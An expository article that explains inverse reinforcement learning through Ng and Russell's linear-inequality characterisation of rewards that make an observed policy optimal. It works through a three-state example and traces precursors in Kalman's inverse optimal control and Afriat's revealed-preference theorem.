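# Inverse reinforcement learning from optimal actions: Ng and Russell's linear inequalities on the reward

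## Markov decision processes and the question of what an agent is rewarded for

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's reward, a number that scores each situation, from its observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies the reward and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed the inverse problem in 1998, and in 2000 Andrew Ng and Russell worked out the mathematics of its simplest case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

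Ng and Russell had two uses in mind for inverse reinforcement learning. A machine might acquire a skill from an expert by first recovering the reward behind the expert's actions, and a scientist might want to know what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is maximising. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that psychologists and neuroscientists now put the second use into practice by fitting such models to animal and human subjects and basing later analyses and experiments on the recovered rewards.

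The simplest case assumes that the agent acts perfectly, and that the observer sees what it does in every possible situation and knows exactly how the world responds to each action. Stating the question precisely takes some vocabulary from the theory of sequential decisions, most of which is easier to follow with a small example.

### A world with three states

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice that operations researchers developed in the 1950s. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on anything that happened earlier, which is what "Markov" refers to. Each state carries a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run.

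The running example has three states and two actions. The demonstrator, the agent that the observer watches, chooses one action but could have taken the other.

| State | Reward | Demonstrator's action leads to | Alternative action leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

So the demonstrator goes from state 1 to 2, then to 3, and stays there. The reward column, written (0, 1, 1), is included for practice, but the observer doesn't have it in the inverse problem.

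Each action a has a square transition matrix P_a, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j under that action. The demonstrator's matrix, written P without a subscript from here on, has the rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1). The alternative's has the rows (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). This world is deterministic, so every entry is 0 or 1. In general, a row can spread its probability over many states, as long as the entries sum to 1. Zhu and colleagues test their method on a 16 by 16 grid where each move has a 10% chance of being replaced by a random choice among the five possible moves. Away from the edges, the row for "up" then has 0.92 for the cell above and 0.02 for each of the four other outcomes.

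The reward here depends only on the state. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) make the same assumption in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and note that Ng and Russell made it for their initial results. Rewards that also depend on the action are common elsewhere, and the theory extends to them, but there are more terms to track.

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, recall the standard result that every finite MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and involves no randomness. An agent therefore gains nothing by basing its choices on the whole history. This is convenient for the inverse problem, because a table with one action per state can describe optimal behaviour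 completely.

### What a state is worth

The agent receives rewards forever, so their plain sum could be infinite. To keep the total finite, each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. With γ = 0.9, the value used throughout, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.9 one step from now and 0.81 two steps from now. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

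The value function v of a policy lists, for each state, the expected discounted sum of rewards that an agent collects if it starts there and follows the policy. Nobody needs to add up infinite sums to find it. The value of a state is the reward in that state plus γ times the value of wherever the agent goes next (on average, if chance plays a part). That sentence is the Bellman equation, and for all states at once it reads

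v = r + γPv.

Under the reward (0, 1, 1), the demonstrator ends up in state 3, where it collects 1 and stays, so v(3) = 1 + 0.9 × v(3), which gives v(3) = 10. In state 2 it collects 1 and moves to state 3, so v(2) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. In state 1 it collects nothing and moves to state 2, so v(1) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The value function is therefore (9, 10, 10).

An action value, usually written Q(s, a), is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy from the next step on. The formula is the same as for the value of a state, except that the first action may differ from the policy's.

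| State | Q of the demonstrator's action | Q of the alternative action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 |
| 3 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 |

Both entries in a row begin with the same immediate reward, since that depends only on the state. The whole difference between two actions lies in where they lead. (With γ = 0 the future would count for nothing, all actions would tie, and watching the agent would tell the observer nothing at all.)

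### When a policy is optimal

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Checking this definition directly means comparing the policy with every other policy. The three-state world has only eight deterministic policies, but the 16 by 16 grid with five moves has 5^256, or about 10^179.

A much shorter test for optimality is to check changes of action one state at a time. A policy is optimal exactly when no such change improves on it, so the grid requires 256 × 4 = 1,024 comparisons. It is easy to show that an optimal policy must pass this test. If switching the action once in some state is a gain, then switching it on every visit to that state is at least as great a gain, so the original policy wasn't optimal.

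The other half is that if no single switch helps, no rival policy does better, even one that combines several changes. Following the rival for one step and then returning to the original policy gains nothing, whatever the starting state. Following it for two steps gains nothing either, because the second step is itself a one-step departure and so is no better than having already returned. The same argument extends to any number of steps. As the number of steps grows, discounting shrinks whatever comes after the last one towards zero, so following the rival forever also gains nothing.

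Belomestny and colleagues put the result as an equation. A deterministic policy is optimal if and only if its values satisfy, in every state s,

v(s) = the largest, over all actions a, of r(s) + γ × (the expected value of v at the next state under a).

This is the Bellman optimality equation. It says that the policy's own action already attains the maximum.

The demonstrator's policy is optimal under the reward (0, 1, 1), since no entry in the right-hand column of the Q table exceeds its neighbour on the left. In state 1 the two entries are equal, so going straight from 1 to 3 would have been just as good, and this reward has two optimal policies. An observer who knows only that an action is optimal can therefore conclude that it is at least as good as the others, but not that it is better.

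### Counting future visits

The Bellman equation can also be solved for v in one go. Moving the term γPv to the left gives (I − γP)v = r, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and so

v = (I − γP)⁻¹ r.

The inverse of I − γP always exists. Each entry of Px is a weighted average of the entries of x, and γ < 1, so for any nonzero x the largest absolute value among the entries of γPx is smaller than that among the entries of x. Therefore x − γPx can be zero only if x is zero.

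Komanduru and Honorio expand the matrix in the formula as the sum I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ and so on. The entry in row i and column j of P² is the probability of being in state j two steps after starting in state i, and likewise for every higher power. The same entry in the full sum is therefore the expected number of times the agent will be in state j if it starts in state i, with later visits counting for less. For the demonstrator, these discounted counts are as follows.

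| Starting state | Visits to 1 | Visits to 2 | Visits to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the top row, the demonstrator is in state 1 only at the start, which contributes 1. It is in state 2 only at the next step, which contributes 0.9. From the second step on, it stays in state 3, which contributes 0.81 + 0.729 + …, or 8.1. Each row adds up to 10, the sum of the discount weights over an infinite horizon.

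This table is called the successor representation, a name that *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces to work by Dayan in 1993. Each column is the value function for a reward of 1 in that column's state and 0 everywhere else, as described in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021). A reward of 1 in state 2 alone gives the demonstrator the values (0.9, 1, 0), and a reward of 1 in state 3 alone gives (8.1, 9, 10). Their sum is (9, 10, 10), the values worked out by hand above.

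For a fixed policy, values are a linear function of the reward. Doubling the reward doubles the values, and adding two rewards adds their values. When the policy is unknown, the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation breaks this linearity, because a change in the reward may change which action is best. In the inverse problem, the policy is fixed and only the reward varies, so the values remain linear in the reward.

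The occupancy measure of a policy is closely related to the table. It is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state, or each state–action pair, from a given start. For a demonstrator that starts in state 1, it is the table's top row, (1, 0.9, 8.1). Some authors scale it. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) multiplies it by 1 − γ, which turns the row into proportions that add up to 1, (0.1, 0.09, 0.81). The scaling makes no substantive difference, but with γ = 0.9 one paper's numbers can be ten times another's. An occupancy measure over state–action pairs also determines the policy, as Belomestny and colleagues note, but only in the states that the agent can reach. A demonstrator that starts in state 3 has the occupancy (0, 0, 10) and never shows what it would do in state 1 or 2.

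We also need the linear program, which is the problem of making a linear function of some unknowns as large or as small as possible while the unknowns satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Geometrically, each inequality keeps the part of space on one side of a flat wall, and the solution is the point furthest in a given direction within the region that remains. Computers solve such problems efficiently even with very many unknowns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that finding an optimal policy is itself a linear program, with one unknown per state and one inequality per pair of state and action. In the three-state world, we make v(1) + v(2) + v(3) as small as possible while keeping each v(s) at least r(s) plus 0.9 times the value of the next state, under either action, which gives six inequalities. One of them, v(3) ≥ 1 + 0.9 × v(3), means v(3) must be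 at least 10. The others then require v(2) to be at least 10 and v(1) at least 9, so the smallest solution is again (9, 10, 10).

### The inverse problem

The observer knows the finite sets of states and actions, the transition matrix P_a for each action, the discount factor γ, and the demonstrator's action in every state. The observer also knows, or assumes, that these actions are optimal for some reward. The goal is to find a reward vector r, with one number per state, under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal.

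The actions are usually relabeled so that the demonstrator's choice has the same name in every state, as in the table for the three-state world. For example, if the demonstrator turned left in state 1 and right in state 2, both choices would get the same name. The names are arbitrary, so relabeling only requires swapping the corresponding rows between the matrices P_a.

The observer is given the demonstrator's full policy, including what the demonstrator would do in states it rarely or never enters, and the exact transition probabilities. A real observer would have only recordings of some runs and estimates of the probabilities. The policy specifies which action the demonstrator takes in each state, but not how strongly the demonstrator prefers that action.

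Optimality is one possible assumption about the demonstrator. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers it alongside two others in which the demonstrator chooses partly at random, and notes that under all three the behaviour does not determine a unique reward. It determines only a feasible reward set, which for an optimal demonstrator contains every reward that makes the observed policy optimal.

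In the three-state world, the observer knows both transition matrices and that γ is 0.9, and sees the demonstrator go from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 3. The reward (0, 1, 1) is in the feasible set, but (0, 0, 1) is not, although it may look like the natural guess for an agent that heads to state 3 and stays there. Under (0, 0, 1), the demonstrator's values are (8.1, 9, 10), the last column of the table of visits. Going directly from state 1 to state 3 would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than the demonstrator's 8.1, so an agent rewarded only in state 3 would have done that instead.

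## Inferring goals from optimal choices in control theory and economics, 1964 to 1998

The reward (0, 0, 1) is ruled out in the three-state world because the demonstrator passed up a shortcut that would have been worth taking under that reward. Control engineers and economists used the same reasoning decades before the term "inverse reinforcement learning" existed. They assumed that a choice was optimal and worked out which goals were compatible with it.

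### Feedback laws and quadratic costs

A feedback law is a policy for a machine whose state consists of continuous quantities, such as position and speed. It sets the control input, such as a motor's force, according to the current state. Normally an engineer chooses a cost and computes the law that minimises it. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the inverse problem of finding every cost for which a given law is optimal. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so Kalman was asking for the feasible reward set, but for a system with continuous states.

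To get a complete answer, Kalman assumed that the machine and the law are both linear and constant over time, that the controller can measure every state variable, that there is only one control input, and that the cost is quadratic. A machine with one state variable x is enough to show how the answer works. Suppose x drifts back to zero by itself while a control u pushes on it:

dx/dt = −x + u.

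The law is u = −kx, and the observer knows k. The task is to find a weight q such that this law minimises the total of qx² + u² over all future time. (Fixing the weight on u² at 1 loses nothing here, since multiplying the whole cost by a positive number changes no decision.)

Under the law, x shrinks at the rate 1 + k, which must be positive for the machine to be stable. The total cost from a starting point x is then Cx², where C = (q + k²)/(2(1 + k)). Pushing a little harder costs more now and saves some cost later, and the two effects balance when u = −Cx. So the law is optimal only if C = k, which gives

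q = k(k + 2).

With k = 1, the weight is 3. With k = −0.5, the machine is still stable, but the weight is −0.75, and a negative weight rewards errors. This law is not optimal for any cost that penalises errors, because it uses effort to push the state away from zero.

Kalman's general condition concerns the "return difference", which is found by cutting the feedback loop at one point, sending in a wave of some frequency and subtracting the wave that comes back. Kalman proved that a stable law is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if this difference is at least as large as the original wave at every frequency. In more practical terms, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) wrote in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* that adding the feedback must reduce the effect of variations in the machine's components. In the example, the squared return difference at frequency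 ω is ((1 + k)² + ω²)/(1 + ω²). This is at least 1 exactly when k(k + 2) ≥ 0, so the frequency test agrees with the sign of q. Stability is a separate requirement, since k = −3 also passes the frequency test but makes x grow without limit.

By 1994, control theorists could also handle several control inputs with unknown weights by writing the problem as a linear matrix inequality. This requires a symmetric matrix, whose entries are linear in the unknowns, to have no negative eigenvalues. Computers solve such problems efficiently, much as they solve linear programs. In the one-variable example with an unknown weight w on u², the conditions are 2(1 + k)C = q + wk² and C = wk, with q at least zero and w positive. They are linear in q, w and C because k is known. Similarly, values in an MDP are linear in the reward once the policy is fixed.

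Obermayer and Muckler wanted to apply the inverse problem to people. In a report for NASA, they took published mathematical models of human operators using a control to cancel an error on a display, and computed the quadratic cost that each operator seemed to be minimising. They had too few equations, because a control law for three state variables contains three numbers, while a quadratic cost on those variables has six weights, even after fixing the weight on the control. They therefore set the weights on products of different variables to zero and solved for the remaining three.

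The results were inconsistent. In one set of eight records, the fitted weight on the third state variable was negative for every operator. Obermayer and Muckler suggested that the operators might have been minimising something that isn't quadratic, such as the absolute size of the error, or responding to a variable that the fitted models left out, rather than behaving badly. When they added such a variable to one of the models, they could find an acceptable cost. They had little data, generally from one person per condition, so their study is weak evidence about human goals. But it shows that an observer who finds no suitable cost may have assumed the wrong family of costs.

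The class of allowed costs can also be too broad. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear law that depends only on the current state is optimal for some quadratic cost, if the cost may include products of state and control. In the example, the cost (u + kx)² is zero when u = −kx and positive otherwise, so it makes the law optimal for any k. An observer therefore learns nothing about the law from knowing that it is optimal in this sense. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, asked when two different costs lead to the same optimal law, and derived necessary and sufficient conditions.

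### What purchases reveal about a buyer

Economists had a similar question about shoppers. In *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a discussion paper that preceded the 1967 journal article, Afriat (1964) asked whether a buyer's purchases, recorded with their prices over a finite number of shopping trips, could be those of someone maximising a utility function within a budget. A utility function gives a score to every possible bundle of goods. According to Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, Afriat was the first to find necessary and sufficient conditions for such data to be consistent with utility maximisation.

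A utility of zero for every bundle would make any purchase optimal. Economists rule this out by assuming that close to every bundle there is another that the buyer likes better, so the buyer always spends the whole budget.

Take two goods and two shopping trips. In both cases below, the buyer purchases one unit of one good and two of the other.

| Case | Trip | Prices | Bundle bought | Amount paid | Price of the other trip's bundle |
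|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 4 | 5 |
| A | 2 | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 4 | 5 |
| B | 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |

In case A, the buyer could never afford the other bundle, so the purchases don't conflict. In case B, the buyer paid 5 for (2, 1) on the first trip when (1, 2) cost only 4. The buyer could have taken (1, 2) and had money left for something slightly better, so (2, 1) must be strictly better than (1, 2). By the same reasoning, the second trip implies that (1, 2) is strictly better than (2, 1), and no utility function can satisfy both.

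Afriat turned this reasoning into inequalities. Each trip i gets an unknown utility number φ_i for the bundle bought and an unknown positive number λ_i, which converts money into utility on that trip. For every pair of trips i and j, the numbers must satisfy

φ_j ≤ φ_i + λ_i × (the price of bundle j on trip i − the amount paid on trip i).

In case A, the inequalities are φ_2 ≤ φ_1 + λ_1 and φ_1 ≤ φ_2 + λ_2. Setting both utilities to 0 and both λ's to 1 satisfies them. In case B, the inequalities are φ_2 ≤ φ_1 − λ_1 and φ_1 ≤ φ_2 − λ_2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −λ_1 − λ_2, which is impossible because both λ's must be positive.

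Afriat's theorem is that the inequalities have a solution if and only if some utility function of the required kind makes every purchase optimal. Fostel, Scarf and Todd set out the argument in both directions in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (2003).

If there is a solution, it gives us a utility function. For each trip i, take the right-hand side of the inequality and let bundle j be any bundle, bought or not. This gives one linear function of the bundle per trip, and the utility of a bundle is the smallest of their values. At the bundle bought on trip j, that trip's function equals φ_j and, by the inequalities, none of the others is lower, so the utility is φ_j. Any other bundle the buyer could afford on trip j cost no more than the amount paid, so trip j's function is at most φ_j there. The utility is therefore also at most φ_j, which means that no affordable bundle was better than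 the one bought. For case A, the utility of a bundle (y, z) is the smaller of 2y + z − 4 and y + 2z − 4. Both purchased bundles have utility 0, and no bundle within either budget has a higher utility.

For the other direction, suppose the buyer does maximise utility. If the buyer could have afforded bundle j on trip i, then bundle i is at least as good as bundle j, and strictly better if bundle j was cheaper. A chain of these comparisons cannot return to its starting bundle if any of them is strict, because that bundle would then be strictly better than itself. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state Afriat's theorem in terms of the absence of such cycles, which economists call the generalised axiom of revealed preference.

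Fostel and colleagues give a short argument that the inequalities have a solution when there are no cycles, for the case where one trip's bundle, at another trip's prices, never costs exactly what was spent on that other trip. On some trip, every other purchased bundle must have cost more than the amount spent. Otherwise, we could go from each trip to another whose bundle was cheaper at the first trip's prices, and with finitely many trips we would eventually form a forbidden cycle. They set that trip aside and solve the inequalities for the rest, one trip at a time in the same way. They then give the remaining bundle a utility low enough to satisfy the inequalities that bound it from above, and a λ large enough to satisfy those in which it bounds the other utilities. Exact ties take more work, and Fostel and colleagues handle them with a refined induction and, separately, with linear programming.

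With n trips there are 2n unknowns and about n² linear inequalities, which linear programming can solve. Fostel and colleagues also describe faster methods, whose running time grows as n³.

### What "non-parametric" means

Afriat's theorem is non-parametric, meaning it does not assume that the utility function has a particular formula with a few adjustable parameters. Suppose an economist instead assumes that the buyer in Case A has linear utility, αy + βz, with positive weights. Such a buyer spends everything on one good unless the ratio of α to β equals the ratio of the prices. Buying both goods at prices (2, 1) therefore requires α = 2β, and buying both at (1, 2) requires β = 2α. No positive weights satisfy both equations, so the economist would have to reject the idea that this buyer maximises utility, although the purchases are consistent.

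Another economist might assume the utility formula y^α z^(1−α), under which the buyer always spends the share α of the budget on the first good. The buyer in case A spends half on each good both times, so the economist would conclude that α is one half and that the two bundles are equally good. Afriat's inequalities allow this answer, but they also allow φ_1 = 1 and φ_2 = 0, or the reverse. Fostel and colleagues warn against reading too much into the utility numbers for this reason. Whenever each bundle was affordable only on its own trip, the numbers can go in any order.

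The result is therefore a set of utilities, which Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021) call a "set valued estimate" in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*. Some properties of the utility can't be inferred however many trips the observer records. The function built from the inequalities is always concave, meaning the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the corresponding average of their utilities. If any acceptable utility fits the data, a concave one does too, so no finite list of such purchases can show that the buyer's utility isn't concave.

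### Estimating rewards in dynamic choice

Afriat's buyer treats each shopping trip separately, but many economic decisions affect which choices will be available later. Economists who study such decisions estimate the parameters of the decision problem itself, which they call structural estimation. In a 1987 example, the economist John Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who managed city bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to replace a bus's engine or keep it running. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, and the reward is minus the cost. Rust assumed that running costs rise with mileage according to a formula with a few unknown parameters. The cost of replacement was also unknown.

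Strict optimality would be a poor assumption for such data. If Zurcher replaced only one of two engines with the same mileage, both choices could be optimal only in an exact tie. Rust therefore added to each action's reward a random shock that Zurcher could see but the researcher could not, which might represent something a mechanic noticed that month. With the distribution Rust chose for the shocks, the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its value, so to the researcher Zurcher follows a softmax policy.

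For each guess at the parameters, a computer solves the MDP and calculates how probable the recorded decisions would be. It searches for the parameters that make those decisions most probable. The researcher can use the estimated costs to predict what Zurcher would do if, for example, new engines became more expensive. Unlike Afriat's inequalities, the method normally gives one answer rather than a set, and it can handle choices that seem inconsistent. But the answer depends on the assumed cost formula and shocks, and Rust also fixed the discount factor in advance.

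### Russell's proposal of 1998

Russell (1998) brought the question into reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page paper for a conference on computational learning theory. He asked how to use records of an agent's behaviour over time, measurements of what it senses and a model of its environment to determine the reward it is optimising.

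Russell already had in mind the two uses that his later paper with Ng would give. The work he cited on animals included research on the gaits of horses. Physiologists had thought that horses change from a trot to a gallop to save energy. In 1991, Claire Farley and Richard Taylor found that horses make the change at a speed where galloping still takes more energy than trotting, but puts smaller peak forces on muscles and bones. Horses carrying weights changed at a lower speed but at the same level of force. Assuming that horses minimise energy would therefore have given the wrong reward, and the tests with added weights helped to show this.

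*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits Russell with the point that an expert's reward carries over to new circumstances better than the expert's policy does. Even a small change in the environment can make a policy useless. Suppose the two actions in state 3 of the three-state world swapped their effects, so that the demonstrator's usual action now led back to state 1. An agent that had copied the policy would leave state 3 every time it got there, while one that had learned the reward (0, 1, 1) could work out a new policy and stay.

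Russell's paper did not provide a method for finding the reward. Kalman's condition applied to linear machines with quadratic costs, and Rust's estimates required a formula for the reward. For a finite MDP in which each state may have any reward, no one had described all the rewards that make an observed policy optimal or given an algorithm for choosing among them. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* did both two years later, again describing the rewards with linear inequalities.

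## Ng and Russell's theorem of 2000: optimal actions as linear inequalities

Ng and Russell's description of the feasible reward set fits on one line. Relabel the actions so that the demonstrator's choice is a₁ in every state. Its transition matrix P_a₁ is then the matrix written P so far. The theorem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* is that the demonstrator's policy is optimal under a reward r if and only if

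(P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The sign ≥ applies to each entry of the vector. With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) inequalities, one for each action the demonstrator did not choose in each state. The observer can compute the matrix that multiplies r, so each inequality is linear in the n unknown rewards.

### From one-step deviations to the inequalities

The demonstrator's values satisfy v = r + γPv, so v = (I − γP)⁻¹ r. Suppose the agent takes some other action a once, in state i, and then returns to the policy. It collects r(i) now and, from the next step on, γ times entry i of P_a v. If the policy is optimal, this is no better than following the policy throughout:

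r(i) + γ(Pv)(i) ≥ r(i) + γ(P_a v)(i).

The immediate reward is the same on both sides and cancels, a step that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, also sets out. Dividing by γ leaves Pv ≥ P_a v for all states at once, and replacing v by (I − γP)⁻¹ r gives the theorem's inequalities. (Dividing requires γ to be positive, so the theorem doesn't apply at γ = 0.)

Each step also works in reverse, so the inequalities hold exactly when no one-step deviation from the policy increases the expected return. We already know from the argument behind the Bellman optimality equation that such a policy is optimal. A direct proof by matrix algebra also compares the policy with any other policy in a single calculation and gives the difference in their values.

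### Proof in both directions

Szepesvári (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes*, requires an optimal policy to do at least as well as every other policy, including those that use the whole history. Since using the history gains an agent nothing, we only need to compare the demonstrator with policies that depend on the current state alone.

Let P′ be a rival's transition matrix and v′ its values. Row i of P′ is row i of one of the matrices P_a, or a weighted average of such rows if the rival chooses at random. Subtracting v′ = r + γP′v′ from v = r + γPv gives

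v − v′ = γ(P − P′)v + γP′(v − v′),

and solving for v − v′ gives

v − v′ = γ(I − γP′)⁻¹(P − P′)v.

The matrix (I − γP′)⁻¹ gives the rival policy's discounted visits to each state from each starting state. None of its entries is negative, and those on the diagonal are at least 1 because the start itself counts as a visit. So the formula multiplies the loss at each state where the rival policy departs from the original, (P − P′)v, by the rival policy's discounted visits to that state.

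Suppose first that all the inequalities hold. Then, for every rival policy, (P − P′)v has no negative entry, and neither does v − v′. The demonstrator's policy is therefore optimal.

Now suppose that the inequality for action a in state i fails. Take the rival that uses a in state i and follows the demonstrator's policy everywhere else. For this rival, entry i of (P − P′)v is negative and the other entries are zero. A rival that starts in state i visits it at least once, so v(i) − v′(i) is negative and the demonstrator's policy isn't optimal. Under the reward (0, 0, 1), for example, entry 1 is −1, and the formula gives the loss of 0.9 found earlier.

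The same formula shows when the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one. If every inequality is strict, a rival that departs from the policy in some state does strictly worse from that state. If some entry is exactly zero, the rival that deviates only there has the same values as the demonstrator and is also optimal. The policy is therefore uniquely optimal if and only if

(P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹ r > 0 for every other action a.

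No reward can satisfy the strict version if another action has the same effect as the demonstrator's in some state. For example, an agent next to a wall may stay where it is whether it waits or walks into the wall. Komanduru and Honorio assume there are no such duplicates.

### What each row counts

Row j of (I − γP)⁻¹ lists the demonstrator's expected discounted visits to each state, starting from state j. Multiplying this matrix by row i of P averages its rows over the states to which the demonstrator's action may lead from state i, and multiplying it by row i of P_a does the same for the other action. Subtracting the second result from the first gives the change in discounted visits to each state when the demonstrator follows the policy in state i instead of deviating once. The inequality holds if these changes, each multiplied by the reward of its state, sum to at least zero.

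In the three-state world with γ = 0.9, the lists are as follows.

| Current state | Visits after following the policy | Visits after deviating once | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 9) | (0, 0, 10) | (0, 1, −1) |
| 2 | (0, 0, 10) | (1, 0.9, 8.1) | (−1, −0.9, 1.9) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 10) | (1, 0.9, 8.1) | (−1, −0.9, 1.9) |

The counts begin at the next step, since the current visit happens whichever action is taken. The next step is undiscounted because we divided by γ in the derivation, so we multiply by γ to get the margin, the difference between the two action values. Under the reward (0, 1, 1), the last row gives −0.9 + 1.9 = 1, so the margin in state 3 is 0.9, which matches the action values of 10 and 9.1 found earlier.

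Two of the three inequalities coincide, because the two actions lead to the same places from state 2 as from state 3. That leaves

r(2) ≥ r(3)

1.9 × r(3) ≥ r(1) + 0.9 × r(2).

The first inequality holds even though the demonstrator settles in state 3 and only passes through state 2. Both routes from state 1 lead to state 3, and they differ only in where the agent is at the next step. The demonstrator chooses state 2 for that step, so a visit to state 2 must be worth at least as much as a visit to state 3.

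The second inequality is about leaving state 3. An agent that leaves once visits state 1 and then state 2 before returning, so these two visits replace two visits to state 3, which are worth 1.9 × r(3) after discounting. Together, the two inequalities also imply r(3) ≥ r(1).

If r(1) is 0 and r(2) is 1, then r(3) can be anything from 0.9/1.9, or about 0.474, to 1. When r(3) is 1, the two routes out of state 1 are equally good, and when it is 0.9/1.9, leaving state 3 is as good as staying there. For values strictly between these, the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one.

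### Why the observer needs the discount factor

The reward (0, 1, 0.4) is just outside this range. Leaving state 3 for one trip round the loop gives the agent 0 and then 1, where staying would give it 0.4 twice. With γ = 0.9, the trip is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and staying is worth 0.4 + 0.36 = 0.76, so an optimal agent would leave. With γ = 0.5, the trip is worth 0.5 and staying is worth 0.6, so it would stay. For a general γ, the second inequality is

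(1 + γ) × r(3) ≥ r(1) + γ × r(2),

which (0, 1, 0.4) satisfies whenever γ is at most two thirds. An observer who wrongly believes that γ is 0.5 would accept this reward, although an agent with γ = 0.9 that maximised it would not behave like the demonstrator.

The observer cannot detect such a mistake from the demonstrator's actions. Written as Pv ≥ P_a v, the inequalities do not contain γ. If the values v satisfy them, then for each γ the reward r = v − γPv has those values and makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. For example, the reward (0, 1, 0.4) has the values (0.7, 1.4, 0.8) at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the reward (−0.56, 0.68, 0.08) has the same values and makes the same policy optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related theorem: whether a given set of policies can be the complete set of optimal policies for some reward does not depend on the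 discount factor. So the observer has to learn γ from something other than the demonstrator's choices in a single world.

A small error in γ might seem harmless, and in the three-state world it only moves the edge of the range a little. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that there is no safe size of error in general. The result covers every model of behaviour that potential shaping leaves unchanged, and optimal behaviour is one of these. (Potential shaping is a change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies for one particular γ.)

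### The cone of feasible rewards and degeneracy

The feasible reward set is a convex cone because the inequalities are linear with zero on the right. Adding two members of the set, or multiplying one by a nonnegative number, gives another member. An observer therefore can't determine the scale of the reward, since (0, 1, 1) and (0, 100, 100) explain the same actions equally well.

Adding the same number to every state's reward does not change any of the inequalities either. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ) whatever the agent does, so the entries in each difference row add up to zero and the added number cancels out.

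In the three-state world, every feasible reward has the form

r = c(1, 1, 1) + a(0, 1, 1) + b(0, 1.9, 0.9),

where c is any number and a and b are at least zero. Substituting this into the inequalities shows that b is r(2) − r(3) and that a is the amount by which the second inequality holds. Geometrically, the set is a wedge with two flat sides that meet along the line of constant rewards. If we drew the three rewards independently from the same bell curve, about 9% of the draws would land in the wedge. Seeing the demonstrator's three actions thus rules out about 91% of such rewards, but leaves infinitely many.

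Some of the remaining rewards are useless. If a and b are both zero, the reward is constant, so all actions tie and every policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction to the subject, notes that the simplest example, a reward of zero, is always a possible solution. Zhu and colleagues point out the same for every other constant.

This problem is called degeneracy. Ng and Russell used the word for the large number of rewards that fit, while Komanduru and Honorio use it more narrowly for the zero reward, which fits any behaviour equally well. The narrower sense, extended to all rewards that explain nothing, is more useful here because having many informative rewards to choose from is a different problem from having one that explains nothing.

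A reward that varies from state to state can still make every policy optimal. Suppose each state includes the weather, and no action affects the weather. If the reward depends only on whether it is sunny, every policy has the same expected return.

Afriat's theory of the buyer rules out degenerate utilities by assuming that there is always something slightly better to buy, which makes it possible for purchases to contradict utility maximisation. Ng and Russell's theorem has no such assumption, so a demonstrator's complete deterministic policy is always consistent with maximising some reward. In the worst case, the only rewards that fit are degenerate ones, such as zero everywhere, which make every action optimal.

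### When an informative reward exists

Komanduru and Honorio give a geometric test for whether anything better than an empty reward exists. They treat each difference row as a point in n-dimensional space. A reward defines a flat surface through the origin, and it makes the demonstrator's policy optimal if no point lies on the wrong side of that surface. Whether a suitable surface exists depends on where the origin lies relative to the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing all the points.

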